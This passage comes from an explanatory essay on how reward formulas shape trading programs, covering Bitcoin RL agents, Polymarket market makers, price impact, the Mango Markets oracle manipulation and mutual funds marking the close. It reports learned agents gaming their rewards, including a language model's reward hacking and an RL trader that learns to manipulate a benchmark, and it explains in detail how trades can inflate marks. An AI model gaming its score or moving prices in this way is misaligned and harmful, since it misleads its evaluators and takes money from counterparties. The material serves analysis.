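| Damped and capped | 6 | −10.3% | −10.2% | +11.88% |
| Sale-by-sale | 6 | −24.2% | −2.7% | +8.74% |
| Trade completion | 11 | −10.9% | +0.6% | +17.61% |
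| Differential Sharpe ratio | 6 | −12.7% | −11.0% | +12.23% |

Only 38 of the 168 runs made money. Buying Bitcoin at the start of the test and selling it at the end would have made 16.25%, and only the best run beat that.

### Trading too often, or closing too soon

The programs trained on the unrealised reward traded often, held positions briefly and used many market orders. This follows from the formula, which includes price changes but no fees. Suppose a program holds one unit and forecasts that the price will fall by 0.01% in the next step. Closing the position with a market order improves its reward by 0.01%, but the fee is 0.075%. Because the reward omits that fee, the program learns to act on forecast price changes far too small to cover the cost of the trade. A program that opens a position with a limit order and closes it with a market order needs a price gain of about 0.06% to break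 even after the rebate, the fee and the price allowance, but any gain above zero increases the unrealised reward.

The mixed reward includes fees but counts price gains twice. If a program buys at 10 and sells at 15, it gets credit for the rise while it holds the unit and again when it sells. Once the position is closed, the total reward is roughly twice the price gain, with fees subtracted only once, so fees have about half the weight they should. This reward did much better than the unrealised one, with seven profitable runs.

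Programs trained on the damped reward tended to close positions too early, either giving up later profits or selling during a temporary dip. Under this formula, every dip leaves a penalty that remains after the price recovers. If ten units fall from 10 to 8 and return to 10, the program's wealth is unchanged but its total reward is −7. Selling as soon as a position shows a gain avoids later penalties.

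The trade-completion reward produced the most profitable runs, although it ignores the size of large gains and losses. Its thresholds depend on the market-order fee, so a program earns the full reward only if it makes more than the cost of trading. A loss of 5% gets the same −1 reward as a loss of 0.075%, so once a position is below the lower threshold, the program can wait for a recovery without risking a larger penalty. The tests did not expose this weakness, and Sadighian reports that the programs closed positions quickly as they neared either threshold.

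### Holding losing positions until the daily close

Under the sale-by-sale reward, programs held positions for long periods through large paper gains and losses. The reward was 0 while they held, whatever the price did. Human investors are also often slow to sell assets that have fallen in price, but the reward formula is enough to explain the programs' behaviour.

For most of the day, the forced close at the end was too far away to solve this, because the discount factor was 0.99 per step. The close did prevent any loss from staying out of the reward for more than a day, and without discounting, the day's rewards would have added up to its settled profit. With discounting, a loss that counted in full if the program closed the position at once counted for less than 1% of its size if the program waited 500 steps, which take about 42 minutes on the time clock.

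Discounting can't be the whole explanation, since it should also have made programs sell winning positions quickly. The delay in rewards probably made learning harder too. A2C learned from 40 steps of rewards at a time, plus its own estimate of later rewards. On the time clock, 40 steps take 200 seconds, so a program that held a position for an hour learned mostly from rewards of zero.

Comparing the clocks supports this. The price clock has fewer steps in a day, so the result of a trade arrives after fewer steps. When Sadighian switched to the price clock, average results improved by 21.5 percentage points for sale-by-sale and 11.4 for trade completion, the two rewards that depend only on closed trades. None of the other five improved by more than 2.5 points. All six profitable sale-by-sale runs used the price clock.

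Even a perfect learner that didn't discount future rewards would have had little reason to sell a losing position early. If the next price change averages zero, selling now and selling at the end of the day give the same expected total before trading costs. Holding the position adds risk, but a reward equal to realised profit doesn't penalise risk. Forcing the program to close its position at the end of the day makes the day's score accurate, but doesn't prevent it from taking large risks before then.

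### How much the Bitcoin results prove

The unrealised reward is unlikely to have failed by chance. The other six rewards made money in 38 of 144 runs, or about 26%. At that success rate, the chance of the unrealised reward failing to make money in all 24 of its runs would be less than one in a thousand if the runs were independent. They were not independent, because they all traded in the same month, but the unrealised reward's average loss of about 26% was also far worse than the results for most of the other rewards.

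This result does not show that rewarding paper gains always fails. The reward left out fees and trading margins, and it penalised unrealised losses as fully as it credited gains. Sadighian did not test a plain reward on changes in marked wealth after fees, which would have shown whether the marks or the missing costs caused the problem. Programs trained on the differential Sharpe ratio, which also left out fees, still had six profitable runs, so the omission did not ruin every program.

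Evidence on the other rewards is weaker. Bitcoin rose strongly during the test, which favoured programs that bought and held. The rise may have contributed to the profitable sale-by-sale runs, whose long holding periods might have led to losses in a falling month. All the programs also lost between 5% and 10% in a crash on 19 January, when the price fell by more than 5% in under 200 seconds.

Sadighian does not report how much the results varied across random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices in training. He mentions repeated seeds only for the differential Sharpe ratio, where some programs learned stable strategies and others learned nothing. With the trade-completion reward, A2C and the time clock held fixed, changing the market information alone produced results from −32.49% to +17.61%. The learning algorithm also mattered, with 29 profitable runs for A2C and 9 for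 PPO. The run that beat buying and holding was the best of 168, and its lead of 1.36 points is no evidence that it would win again.

Even a much longer test may not be enough. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (2026), a benchmark of trading agents built on language models, found that a single run over a year could not distinguish most of the models. A simple trend-following rule made more than any of the agents, and no run had statistically significant alpha, the part of profit that exposure to the market doesn't explain.

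### Newer rewards for trading programs

In *Market Making Strategies with Reinforcement Learning*, Fernández Vicente (2025) reports a cleaner comparison, first published in 2023. He trained the same market maker on four kinds of reward in a simulated stock market, with five experiments for each setting. One reward counted only the trading margin and the cost of reducing inventory with market orders, and left out every change in the value of the stock, even after a sale. If a program bought at 9.90 when the mid-price was 10 and sold at 8.10 when it was 8, it would get a reward of +0.20 despite losing 1.80 on the trade.

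As expected from the formula, this program bought far too much. It held 16,569 units on average, and its marked wealth averaged about 17% below the starting level. With Spooner and Savani's damping at η = 0.1, the average inventory was 2,975 units and marked wealth rose by 17.27%. A fixed penalty on each unit kept inventory close to zero, but the gain was only 1.02%.

Fernández Vicente's own reward counts changes in the value of the inventory and adds a penalty that depends on the program's inventory relative to its cash. The program gained 28.05% with a light penalty and 1.72% with a penalty five times as heavy. These figures include unsold inventory at its marked value, since the programs did not have to sell it before he measured their wealth. This matters most for the programs that held thousands of units.

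*Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning Market Making* (2026) also trained a market maker on profit realised sale by sale. Without the penalty for high inventory and low cash, the program quoted wider gaps between its buying and selling prices, and the paper suggests that it did so to discourage other traders from dealing with it. It may have avoided taking positions, whereas Sadighian's programs kept theirs open.

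The penalised program earned more and quoted narrower gaps. Its episodes were short at first and lengthened during training. The evidence for the penalty is modest because the paper compares one pair of training curves, on simulated prices with constant volatility, and reports no variation across seeds.

Cheridito and Weiss show that a program can learn from marks at every step without speculating or trading too much. Unlike Sadighian's unrealised reward, theirs includes cash flows and has no discounting. In their main experiments, each episode lasted ten minutes, with 20 decisions, and the program had to sell or buy back its whole inventory at the end. Its average inventory stayed close to zero. Market orders made up less than 3% of its order volume, almost all from the final forced trade. In the hardest simulated market, the version that placed up to 20 units at a time earned 4.99 per unit,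 against 2.05 for the best of three simple quoting rules. Cheridito and Weiss did not compare the program with one trained without the marks, so the results can't show how much the marks sped up learning.

For some tasks, counting only sales is enough. In *Reinforcement Learning for Trade Execution with Market and Limit Orders* (2025), the program has to sell a block of shares. Its reward is the cash it receives minus what those shares would have fetched at the first bid price. It must sell any remaining shares at the end of the episode, so it can delay a bad result only until then. *Reinforcement Learning for Speculative Trading under Exploratory Framework* (2026) studies a trader who chooses when to open and close a position and is rewarded only at closing. A trader who never closes the position gets no reward, however large the paper loss.

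*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) trains a currency-trading program with a reward that has 11 parts. The main part, with a weight of 1, is the change in the account's value after costs. Another, with a weight of 0.03, is a bonus for keeping a position open while it remains profitable and has not fallen far from its peak. Like any repeated reward for the same paper gain, this bonus discourages selling. Its low weight limits the effect at each step, but the bonus still adds up over a long holding period.

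### Better forecasts and lower profits

A reward can also go wrong by ignoring the size of gains and losses. Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025), in *The Losing Winner*, trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, to predict whether Bitcoin would rise, fall or stay roughly level the next day. The model learned first from labelled examples and then from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, plus a check on the format. It became much more accurate than the untrained version but earned a lower return in simulated trading.

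A trader who correctly predicts nine daily rises of 1% and then holds through one unexpected fall of 12% is right 90% of the time but loses about 4%. Jang and colleagues' reward counts all ten predictions equally. They call the result reward hacking, another name for gaming the score. No paper gain was involved, because the model was rewarded for a forecast and held nothing when it received the reward.

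*Trading-R1* (2025) addresses this fault by basing the reward on how an asset performs relative to the market over a fixed period. The model chooses one of five recommendations, from strong sell to strong buy. The reward for a correct call grows with the price move, minus a trading cost, and calls in the wrong direction are penalised more heavily. Because the period is fixed, the model can't raise its score by waiting for a better time to count the result.

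A trader's profit depends on more than forecasts. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept the forecasting model unchanged and varied the rules that turned its predictions into trades in prediction markets, where people bet on future events. Rules for choosing trades, setting their size and limiting risk improved the results, but the sample was small and the paper describes its findings as preliminary.

Fees can also wipe out the profits of models that were not trained on Sadighian's unrealised reward. In a 2025 contest, six general-purpose language models traded cryptocurrency with real money. According to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can't trade crypto*, the organiser, Nof1, found that the models traded too often in early runs and lost their small gains to fees. Overtrading is therefore weak evidence of which reward an agent was trained on. Two of the models had doubled their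 money by 27 October but finished with profits of $489 and $2,232. The other four lost between $3,081 and $6,267.

Reversals like these are common in a larger record of live trading by language models. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 6,400 closed positions. In 43.2% of them, the price moved at least 3% in the agent's favour within 24 hours, but the agents closed nearly half of those positions at a loss. The median best price movement was +2.48%, while the median realised result was −0.33%. This gap overstates how badly the agents timed their sales, because even an agent that sold at random would fall short of the best price in hindsight.

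## Two learners sharing one trading desk, on contracts that pay 0 or 1

Sadighian's Bitcoin programs had to close every position at the end of the day at whatever price the market offered. A prediction-market contract needs no forced sale because it pays a fixed amount once the outcome is known. On Polymarket, a large prediction market, holders redeem winning contracts for $1 each, and losing ones become worthless. Some markets settle by a fixed comparison of asset prices, while others let people dispute the proposed outcome. Until a contract settles, its price is only a mark. Traders often read a price of 0.90 as a 90% chance of a payout, but Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets*, notes that the price also depends on fees, traders' wealth and their attitudes to risk.

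Nechepurenko gives an example with 1,000 contracts bought at 0.60. The price rises to 0.90, for a paper gain of 300, but the event doesn't happen and the contracts lose 900. The total is −600, whatever the last price before settlement. A buyer who paid in full loses the purchase price and owes nothing. A trader who takes the same position with leverage, putting up only 120 as collateral, has 420 in the account when the price is 0.90 and ends up owing 480. Prices before settlement matter to this trader if a fall triggers a forced sale. If a scorer counted negative wealth as zero, an agent could learn to take on as much leverage as possible, because it would keep the gains and escape part of the losses.

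*PredictionMarketBench* (Arora and Malpani, 2026) values every position at its payout before an episode ends. Its episodes replay recorded orders from Kalshi, a US-regulated exchange. Each agent started each of four episodes with $1,000. A small language model, gpt-4.1-nano, lost $110.62 in total, with large losses at settlement. An agent that placed small random orders lost $5.13, mainly because it traded 83 contracts, compared with the language model's 2,077. In the Bitcoin episode, the language model's account fell as much as 36% below an earlier peak but finished only 6.5% below its starting value.

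A payout accurately measures what a contract was worth, but it is a noisy measure of skill. A contract with a fair price of 0.50 always settles 0.50 above or below that price, so a trader with an average advantage of 0.02 per contract would need 625 independent contracts to bring the standard error of its average profit down to 0.02. Arora and Malpani's best agent, a simple rule that bought at unusually low prices and sold at unusually high ones, made $66.68, of which $64.10 came from one episode.

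*Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead ranks language models by cash plus open positions valued at the current bid. If bids are fair forecasts, this gives the same average score as waiting for the payouts, with less noise. But an agent that holds an overpriced contract when the evaluation ends keeps credit for a gain that the payout might have erased.

### The market maker's reward and its final mark

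Lejmi (2026), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Market Making on Prediction-Market Order Books*, trained market makers on recordings of 417 Polymarket markets. Each market is a bet on whether Bitcoin will finish a five-minute period above or below a reference price. The training data come from four days in April and May 2026 and the test data from 11 June. An episode has 250 steps, which typically cover the last two minutes before the outcome.

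The basic reward at each step has the same form as Spooner and Savani's, the gap earned on trades plus the revaluation of inventory:

reward = units bought × (mid-price − price paid) + units sold × (price received − mid-price) + previous inventory × change in mid-price

Prices are in ticks, the smallest price steps the market allows. For example, a program holds two units while the mid-price rises from 50 to 51, and buys a third at 49. Its reward is 4, with 2 for the purchase and 2 for the revaluation. Its cash falls by 49 and its inventory rises from 2 × 50 = 100 to 3 × 51 = 153, so its marked wealth also rises by 4. Over an episode, the rewards therefore add up to the change in marked wealth.

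The sum is exact only if the scorer values each trade at the mid-price at the end of the step. Lejmi's implementation uses the step's average mid-price. If the program buys at 49 during a step in which the mid-price averages 50 and ends at 48, the reward is +1 even though marked wealth has fallen by 1. The next revaluation starts from 48, so the total never includes the difference of 2. The error favours purchases just before a fall and sales just before a rise, which are the trades a market maker most needs to avoid.

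The rewards and the test score also leave out the contracts' final payout of 0 or 1, even though the episodes run up to the outcome. Lejmi defines portfolio value as cash plus inventory at the mid-price, and describes the test score as the cash left after closing any remaining position. The difference from the payout is usually small if the price is already close to 0 or 1. But if Bitcoin is still near its reference price, a contract may be priced at 0.50, which is 50 one-cent ticks away from either payout. The best program in the thesis lost 4.3 ticks per episode on average, so a few such contracts could change its result noticeably.

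If the last mid-price is a fair forecast, leaving out the payout doesn't change the average score. But the program may have just bought contracts from better-informed traders that are about to become worthless, and scoring them at the mid-price then overstates the result. Adding leftover inventory × (payout − last mid-price) to the final reward corrects this. Apart from the error in valuing trades within a step, the total then depends only on cash and payouts.

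### Why market makers learn not to trade

Lejmi built on a simulator from *JaxMARL-HFT* (2025), in which Mohl, Frey and colleagues trained a market maker on a year of orders in Amazon shares. According to Lejmi, the market maker learned not to trade in 61.1% to 97.7% of its actions, depending on the random seed. None of Mohl and colleagues' market-making strategies made a net profit, and the average loss was about 0.2 ticks.

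Not trading gives a reward of exactly 0, while the reward for quoting is noisy. Suppose a purchase earns 1 tick, the program holds the unit for ten steps, and the mid-price moves with a standard deviation of 2 ticks per step. The revaluations add noise with a standard deviation of about 6.3 ticks, so the program needs about 40 such trades to average the noise down to the size of the gain. The noise makes a profitable way of quoting hard to find, although it doesn't lower the average reward. An untrained program quotes badly, so it may learn that trading loses money before it learns to avoid the losing trades.

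An inventory penalty adds to the problem because it is smallest when the program holds nothing. In the same example, a penalty of 0.2 ticks per step for holding one unit adds up to 2 ticks over ten steps, which turns an average gain of 1 tick into a loss of 1. Mohl and colleagues used a penalty that grows with the square of the inventory, so the penalty for two units is four times the penalty for one. They found that it increased the share of steps without trades but also improved the program's portfolio value.

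Avoiding trades may also have been the right response, since not trading is the best policy if every available way of quoting loses money. The simulator cancelled the program's unfilled orders at every step unless the program quoted the same price again, so the program often lost its place in the queue. Mohl and colleagues suspect that this made profitable market making difficult.

Removing the option not to trade doesn't solve the problem. When Lejmi removed that option in a preliminary experiment, the program mostly quoted several ticks outside the best prices, where nobody traded with it. Lejmi therefore kept the option and limited inventory with a cap of four units rather than through the reward. Some programs also had a loss stop, which blocks new positions once the episode's losses pass a threshold. The threshold starts loose and tightens during training, so that the program can make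 mistakes early on.

### A quoter and a risk manager

In Lejmi's single-agent program, the gap earned on trades became positive during training, but larger losses on inventory outweighed it. Lejmi then divided the work between two learners. The quoter offers to buy and sell. The risk manager can't quote, but it can close some or all of the quoter's positions. Each trains on its own reward and treats the other as part of the market:

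quoter's reward = gap earned on trades

risk manager's reward = revaluation of inventory − cost of closing positions

In principle, the two rewards add up to the desk's change in marked wealth. But the quoter receives its reward at each trade, and the risk manager takes the gain or loss from later price changes. If the quoter buys at 49 when the mid-price is 50, it gets +1. If the mid-price then falls to 47, the risk manager gets −3 and the desk is down 2. Ten such trades would give the quoter +10 and cost the desk 20. The same incentive led Fernández Vicente's program to buy far too much.

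Lejmi's first remedy is to blend each learner's own reward with half of the desk's total:

blended reward = (1 − λ) × own reward + λ × desk total ÷ 2

With λ = 0, the two rewards stay separate, and with λ = 1, both learners get the same reward. The blended rewards always add up to the desk total. Lejmi used λ = 0.3, which gives the quoter 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−2) ÷ 2 = +0.4 for the bad purchase, so the quoter would still learn to make it. This reward would fall to zero only at λ = 0.5.

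The second remedy is a markout, a delayed charge or credit for how the mid-price moves after the quoter trades:

markout = coefficient × net units bought × change in mid-price over the next five steps

Lejmi used a coefficient of 0.3 when the markout was the only remedy. If the 3-tick fall happens within those five steps, the charge is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 and the quoter keeps 0.1. With both remedies, Lejmi used a coefficient of 0.15, phased in over the first 30% of training. Once it is fully phased in, the same fall makes the quoter's reward for the purchase 0.4 − 0.45 = −0.05.

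| Quoter's reward | Reward for the bad purchase | Later price fall that cancels the 1 tick earned |
|---|---|---|
| Bare split | +1 | None |
| Blend, λ = 0.3 | +0.40 | 5.7 ticks |
| Markout, coefficient 0.3 | +0.10 | 3.3 ticks |
| Both, with markout coefficient 0.15 | −0.05 | 2.8 ticks |
| Desk total, for comparison | −2 | 1 tick |

Even with both remedies, the quoter gains from some trades that cost the desk money. A larger markout coefficient would remove those gains, but it would also reward the quoter more for guessing where the price will go. The markout still relies on a mark rather than settlement, because it uses the price five steps later, which is only two or three seconds in a typical episode. It also isn't potential-based shaping, so the rewards no longer add up to the desk's result.

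The risk manager gets a similar but much smaller adjustment after it closes a position. If it sells and the price then rises, it loses some reward, which discourages it from closing everything at once.

### Results on markets the programs had not seen

Lejmi compared six configurations. The baseline was Mohl and colleagues' market maker, retrained on the Polymarket data. The redesigned single agent saw more of the order book, had a wider choice of quotes, and worked under the tighter inventory cap and a loss stop. Both used a reward with Spooner and Savani's asymmetric damping. The last column below divides the average loss by the number of units traded in an episode. The result is approximate because the volume figures may come from training.

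| Configuration | Final value per episode, ticks | Units traded per step | Steps with the no-trade action | Loss per unit traded, ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −46.1 | 0.056 | 19.2% | 3.3 |
| Redesigned single agent | −9.6 | 0.032 | 4.4% | 1.2 |
| Bare split | −72.3 | 0.112 | 1.6% | 2.6 |
| Split with blend | −41.0 | 0.068 | 4.7% | 2.4 |
| Split with markout | −5.9 | 0.032 | 20.4% | 0.7 |
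| Split with both and a loss stop | −4.3 | 0.022 | 19.7% | 0.8 |

An agent that never traded would have scored 0 and beaten all six, so Lejmi does not claim that any of them is profitable on average.

The ranking of the four split desks matches the order predicted from the break-even price falls. The bare split traded the most and lost the most, the blend helped somewhat, and the markout helped much more. Lower volume explains part of the improvement, but the loss per unit also fell sharply with the markout, so the quoter probably learned to avoid some bad trades as well as to trade less. The version with both remedies had the best final value, but its loss per unit was no better than with the markout alone. Its loss stop also limited losses from the start of training, so the comparison can't show how much the combined reward contributed.

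Because the redesigned single agent chose the no-trade action less often than the baseline, Lejmi concludes that it traded more often. But it traded 43% fewer units. It could also quote up to 13 ticks from the best prices, compared with five for the baseline, and distant quotes rarely result in trades. So the agent may still have avoided trading by means other than the no-trade action, as the program in the preliminary experiment did.

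During training, the bare split's result on unseen markets worsened from −47.3 to −71.5 ticks while its learners' rewards kept improving. The blended version worsened from −24.3 to −40.3 ticks. The quoter seems to have gamed its reward by collecting on trades that hurt the desk, but the learners probably also overfitted to the four training days. Lejmi reports that these two desks deteriorated only on unseen markets, and if the split reward were the only cause, marked wealth on the training markets should have worsened too.

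A second test ran each final desk on 48 unseen stretches of trading, always using its most probable action. The bare split lost money in 45 of them, the blend in 39, the markout in 6 and the combined version in 8. The markout and the combined version made 133 and 67 ticks in total, or about 2.8 and 1.4 per stretch. These small profits don't outweigh the average losses in the table, particularly since Lejmi trained each configuration with only one random seed. The simulation also charged no trading fees, and the traders in the recordings could not react to the programs' quotes.

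## Traders who move the price that values their own holdings

In a live market, unlike in the recordings Lejmi used, an agent's purchases push the price up and its sales push it down. This effect, called price impact, lets an agent raise the price at which its holdings are valued by buying more.

### A paper profit of 50 that nobody could collect

Suppose a good costs 10 and each unit the agent buys raises the price by 0.01. Each unit trades halfway between the price before and the price after, so the first costs 10.005 and the hundredth 10.995. The agent pays 1,050 for 100 units. The price is now 11, so a scorer who values the holding at the current price records 1,100, a paper gain of 50. But each unit the agent sells lowers the price by 0.01, so selling all 100 brings in only 1,050 and the agent makes no profit.

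For a starting price p₀, an impact of k per unit and a purchase of Q units:

cost = p₀Q + ½kQ²

marked value = (p₀ + kQ) × Q = p₀Q + kQ²

paper gain = ½kQ²

The paper gain grows with the square of the number of units bought. An agent that buys 200 units pays 2,200 for a holding marked at 2,400, so its paper gain is 200.

The four scoring rules from the ten-unit example give different results. In the table, the agent starts with none of the good, each purchase or sale takes one step, and nobody else moves the price.

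| Scoring rule | Buys 100, holds them | Buys 100, sells all | Buys 100, sells 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on changes | +50 | +50 − 50 = 0 | +50 − 37.50 = +12.50 |
| Gains-only reward | +50 | +50 | +50 |
| Sale-by-sale reward | 0 | 0 | +12.50 |
| End settlement | 0 | 0 | 0 |

None of these strategies makes any money. Under the gains-only reward, the agent no longer has to look for a volatile asset, because it can create the price swings itself and earn a reward of 50 each time it buys and sells. Under the sale-by-sale reward, the agent can score by selling only part of its holding. Its average cost is 10.50, and the first 50 units sell for an average of 10.75. The other 50 would sell for an average of only 10.25, a loss of 12.50, but that loss isn't counted in the score as long as the agent keeps them.

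The same purchase adds more to an agent's paper wealth if the agent already has a large holding. If it holds 500 units valued at 10 each, buying another 100 raises the price to 11, which adds 500 to the marked value of the old units as well as the 50 gained on the new ones. Selling all 600 units from a price of 11 would bring in 4,800. If the agent had bought nothing, it would have kept the 1,050 that the new units cost and could have sold its 500 units from a price of 10 for 3,750, which also makes 4,800 in total.

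### Valuing a holding by the cost of selling it

Caccioli, Bouchaud and Farmer (2012), in *A proposal for impact-adjusted valuation*, argue that a market price only tells an owner what a very small sale would bring. They propose valuing a position at the price its owner could expect from selling all of it. Early theory predicted linear impact, as in the example above, but they cite strong evidence that the price moves fastest at the start of a large order and more slowly as it continues. The expected impact of trading Q shares, as a fraction of the price, is

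I(Q) = Yσ√(Q/V)

Here σ is the asset's daily volatility, V is the number of shares traded in a day, and Y is a constant of about 1. Selling four times as many shares moves the price twice as far. The average price over the whole sale gives the impact-adjusted value:

value = p₀Q × (1 − ⅔I(Q))

Under the square-root rule, if selling the whole holding would push the price down by 9%, the holding is worth 6% less than its mark. The discount is two-thirds of the final price fall, whereas with linear impact it would be half. It is larger under the square-root rule because most of the fall happens early in the sale and lowers the price of all the shares sold after it.

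This valuation removes the paper profit an agent makes when its own buying raises the price. Suppose an agent buys shares that would have cost 1,000 at the old price, and its purchase drives the price up by 10%. It pays about 1,067, and the shares are worth 1,100 at the new market price, a paper gain of 33. Their impact-adjusted value is about 1,027, so the agent instead records a loss of 40, which is what it would expect to lose if it sold everything straight away.

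The proposal matters most for investors who borrow. Leverage is the value of an investor's assets divided by their equity, the part left after debts. An investor with assets marked at 900 and debts of 800 has equity of 100 and leverage of 9. If selling everything lowers the price by 15%, the sale brings in 810 and the investor keeps 10. If it lowers the price by 19%, the sale brings in about 786, too little to repay the debt. An investor can't expect to repay the debt once leverage × I(Q) exceeds 3/2, because the expected discount on the sale is then larger than the equity.

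Investors who value their holdings at the current price see the risk from their leverage too late. Caccioli and colleagues show that when an investor borrows to build up a position, the purchases push up the price, which increases the investor's apparent equity and makes leverage look lower than it is. When the investor starts to sell, measured leverage rises at first, because the falling price reduces the value of the unsold shares faster than the sales reduce the debt.

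The square-root formula describes orders that traders split up and execute gradually, usually for no more than about 20% of the shares traded over the same period. It underestimates the impact of a rushed sale. Caccioli and colleagues recommend measuring volatility and volume over a long period, perhaps six months, and leaving out the last week. Otherwise a sudden shock would lower valuations, which could lead investors to sell and cause a further fall. The long period also makes the formula harder to game. If the scorer used only recent data, an agent could halve its own discount by trading with itself until the recorded volume had quadrupled.

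### How a trader borrowed against a price he had pushed up

Mango Markets was a cryptocurrency exchange that ran on automated software and let users borrow against the marked value of their positions. In October 2022, the trader Avraham Eisenberg turned a paper gain there into cash without selling the position.

The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) described the trades in a civil complaint. According to the Futures and Derivatives Law Report's *CFTC Alleges Manipulative Trading on a Decentralized Digital Asset Platform* (2023), Eisenberg opened two anonymous accounts and funded each with $5 million of a token designed to be worth one dollar. One account took a $19 million long position, which gains when the price rises, in over 400 million contracts on MNGO, the exchange's own token. The other took a short position, which gains when the price falls. DL News' *Prosecutors appeal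 acquittal of Mango Markets exploiter Avraham Eisenberg* describes this as trading with himself.

Mango valued the contracts using an oracle, a data feed that brings outside information into automated software. The oracle averaged the price of MNGO on three other exchanges, so anyone who bought enough of the token there could raise the value of contracts held on Mango. The CFTC's *Release Number 8647-23* (2023) calls the scheme "oracle manipulation". American Banker's *CFTC sues trader over alleged $114 million Mango Markets crypto swaps scam* reports that the price allegedly rose by 1,300% within minutes.

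A 1,300% rise multiplies a price by 14, so a $19 million position would be worth $266 million, a paper gain of $247 million. Mango's software accepted the position as collateral, and Eisenberg borrowed and withdrew about $114 million in cryptocurrency that belonged to other users of the exchange.

If the short position was the same size, the second account lost as much as the first gained, so together they made nothing. But the software assessed each account separately. The long account could borrow against its whole gain, while the short account had only $5 million to lose and Eisenberg could abandon it. An agent scored on one account while controlling another could do the same on a smaller scale by making losing trades in the unscored account.

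A scorer who counted only the cash that left Mango would have recorded a realised gain of $114 million. To avoid that error, the scorer has to subtract the debt. Even then, a borrower who can walk away from the debt leaves the lender with collateral that nobody will buy at the marked price.

### Whether pushing up the price was a crime

Eisenberg called what he had done a "successful and legal trading strategy". The Justice Department's *Man convicted 110 million cryptocurrency scheme* reports that a New York jury convicted him in 2024 of commodities fraud, commodities market manipulation and wire fraud, in what a prosecutor called the first case of open-market manipulation involving cryptocurrency.

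Judge Arun Subramanian overturned all three of Eisenberg's convictions in May 2025. But the court found that Eisenberg had manipulated the price of MNGO to obtain the loans, according to WilmerHale's *Reversals of Fraud Charges Highlight Difficulties in Bringing Market Manipulation Cases* (2025). The judge threw out the two commodities convictions because prosecutors had not shown that the offences took place in New York, where they had brought the case.

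He acquitted Eisenberg of wire fraud for a different reason. Fraud requires a false statement or a broken promise. Prosecutors argued that by pressing the "borrow" button, Eisenberg had implied that his collateral was valuable. The judge replied that the platform had measured the collateral automatically, so Eisenberg had made no false statement. Mango also had no terms of service, and the judge saw no evidence that its "borrow" function required anyone to repay.

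Prosecutors appealed against the acquittal. According to DL News, they argued in a filing on 22 December 2025 that the ordinary meaning of "borrow" includes an intention to repay, and that Mango told borrowers in its user guide to pay interest and keep a "Health Ratio" above zero. They also compared the software to the programs that banks use to approve loans, and pointed out that people at Mango could pause or change it.

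The judge's reasoning is relevant to anyone who writes a scoring rule. An agent can push up a mark without lying, because the scorer's formula produces the false value. An instruction to be honest would therefore not clearly forbid this behaviour. The designer would have to prohibit trades made to move the mark, or choose a mark that such trades can't move.

### Buying just before the close

End settlement gives a correct score in the 100-unit example because the agent has to sell its own units in the market. Many contracts instead pay their holders in cash based on an official closing price. An agent holding such contracts can profit from a price that lasts only a few minutes.

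Suppose an agent owns H contracts that each pay the closing price of the good. Just before the close, it buys Q units of the good, which raises the closing price by kQ. By the time it can sell those units, the price has returned to its old level, so the agent loses ½kQ² on them. Its net profit from the purchase is

profit = kQH − ½kQ²

With 100 contracts, an impact of 0.01 and a purchase of 100 units, the agent gains an extra 100 on the contracts and loses 50 on the units. Its settled wealth rises by 50, paid for by the people on the other side of the contracts. The most profitable purchase is always Q = H, which earns ½kH², so an agent with ten times as many contracts can make a hundred times as much if the impact stays linear. Large positions tied to a thinly traded good, like Eisenberg's, are therefore the most dangerous.

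*Leaning for the Tape* (Carhart, Kaniel and colleagues, 2002) found signs of the same behaviour among managers of US mutual funds. A fund calculates the value of its own shares from the closing prices of its holdings. A manager who buys more of those holdings in the last minutes of a quarter can improve that quarter's results at the expense of the next. US regulators consider this illegal and call it "marking the close".

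The first part of the study covers daily returns on 2,829 funds from 1985 to 1997. On the last trading day of the year, 80% of funds beat the S&P 500 index of large US companies. On the next trading day, only 37% did. At the end of the other three quarters, the figures were 62% and 40%. Month-ends in the middle of a quarter showed little or no such effect, so the pattern is hard to attribute to monthly flows of money into retirement accounts.

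The distortion ranged from about 0.5% a year for funds that held shares of large companies to well over 2% for funds that held shares of small ones, whose prices are easier to move. Investors could turn these paper gains into cash by selling their fund shares back at the calculated value. Anyone who sold at the inflated price took money from those who stayed.

Carhart and colleagues tested two possible motives for moving prices. One was to beat the S&P 500. If managers were doing this, unusually few funds should have finished the year just below the index and unusually many just above it. The 15,541 yearly results didn't show this pattern. In 86 of them the fund finished 0.1 percentage points below the index, in 81 it matched the index, and in 74 it finished 0.1 points above.

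The other motive is to improve an already high rank. Investors send much more new money to funds at the very top, so a small improvement is worth more to a leading fund than to an average one. The data fit this explanation. Funds in the top 5% for the year so far beat the index by an average of 1.11 percentage points on the last day, compared with 0.62 for the rest. On the first day of the new year they trailed the index by 0.64 points, compared with 0.35 for the rest.

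Trading at the end of the day supports the same conclusion. In the last half-hour of the year, shares of the smallest fifth of companies rose by more than 1%, compared with 0.26% in the last half-hour of other quarters. Shares of the largest companies rose by only a few hundredths of a percent. Trading was also heavier than in the last half-hour of ordinary days, and the shares owned by the best-performing funds rose more than similar shares.

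Carhart and colleagues had no records of individual managers' orders, so they could not show who made the trades. Funds often own the same shares, so a few managers may have raised the results of many others. Tax-related trading also makes the year-end results harder to interpret, and small companies' shares did not fall back the day after year-end. They did fall back after the other quarter-ends, which is better evidence of temporary pressure on prices.

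A program can learn to do this without being told to manipulate the price. With 100 contracts in the example above, buying a single unit before the close adds 1 to the payout and costs half a cent. Each further unit raises the total reward until the agent has bought 100. Trial and error can easily lead the agent to manipulation because each small step towards it earns a higher reward than the last.

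*Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer, Rauterberg and Wellman, 2023) simulates a market in which one trader has outside holdings whose value depends on a benchmark, a reference price calculated from trades in that market. The other traders followed simple rules and had no stake in the benchmark. Using deep reinforcement learning, the first trader learned strategies that moved the benchmark in its favour. It made less from trading but gained more on its outside holdings. Its reward included those holdings, so the result shows that a learner will find manipulation when doing so raises its reward. The experiment did not test whether a learner would manipulate a benchmark for any other reason.

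### Voting on whether a contract should pay

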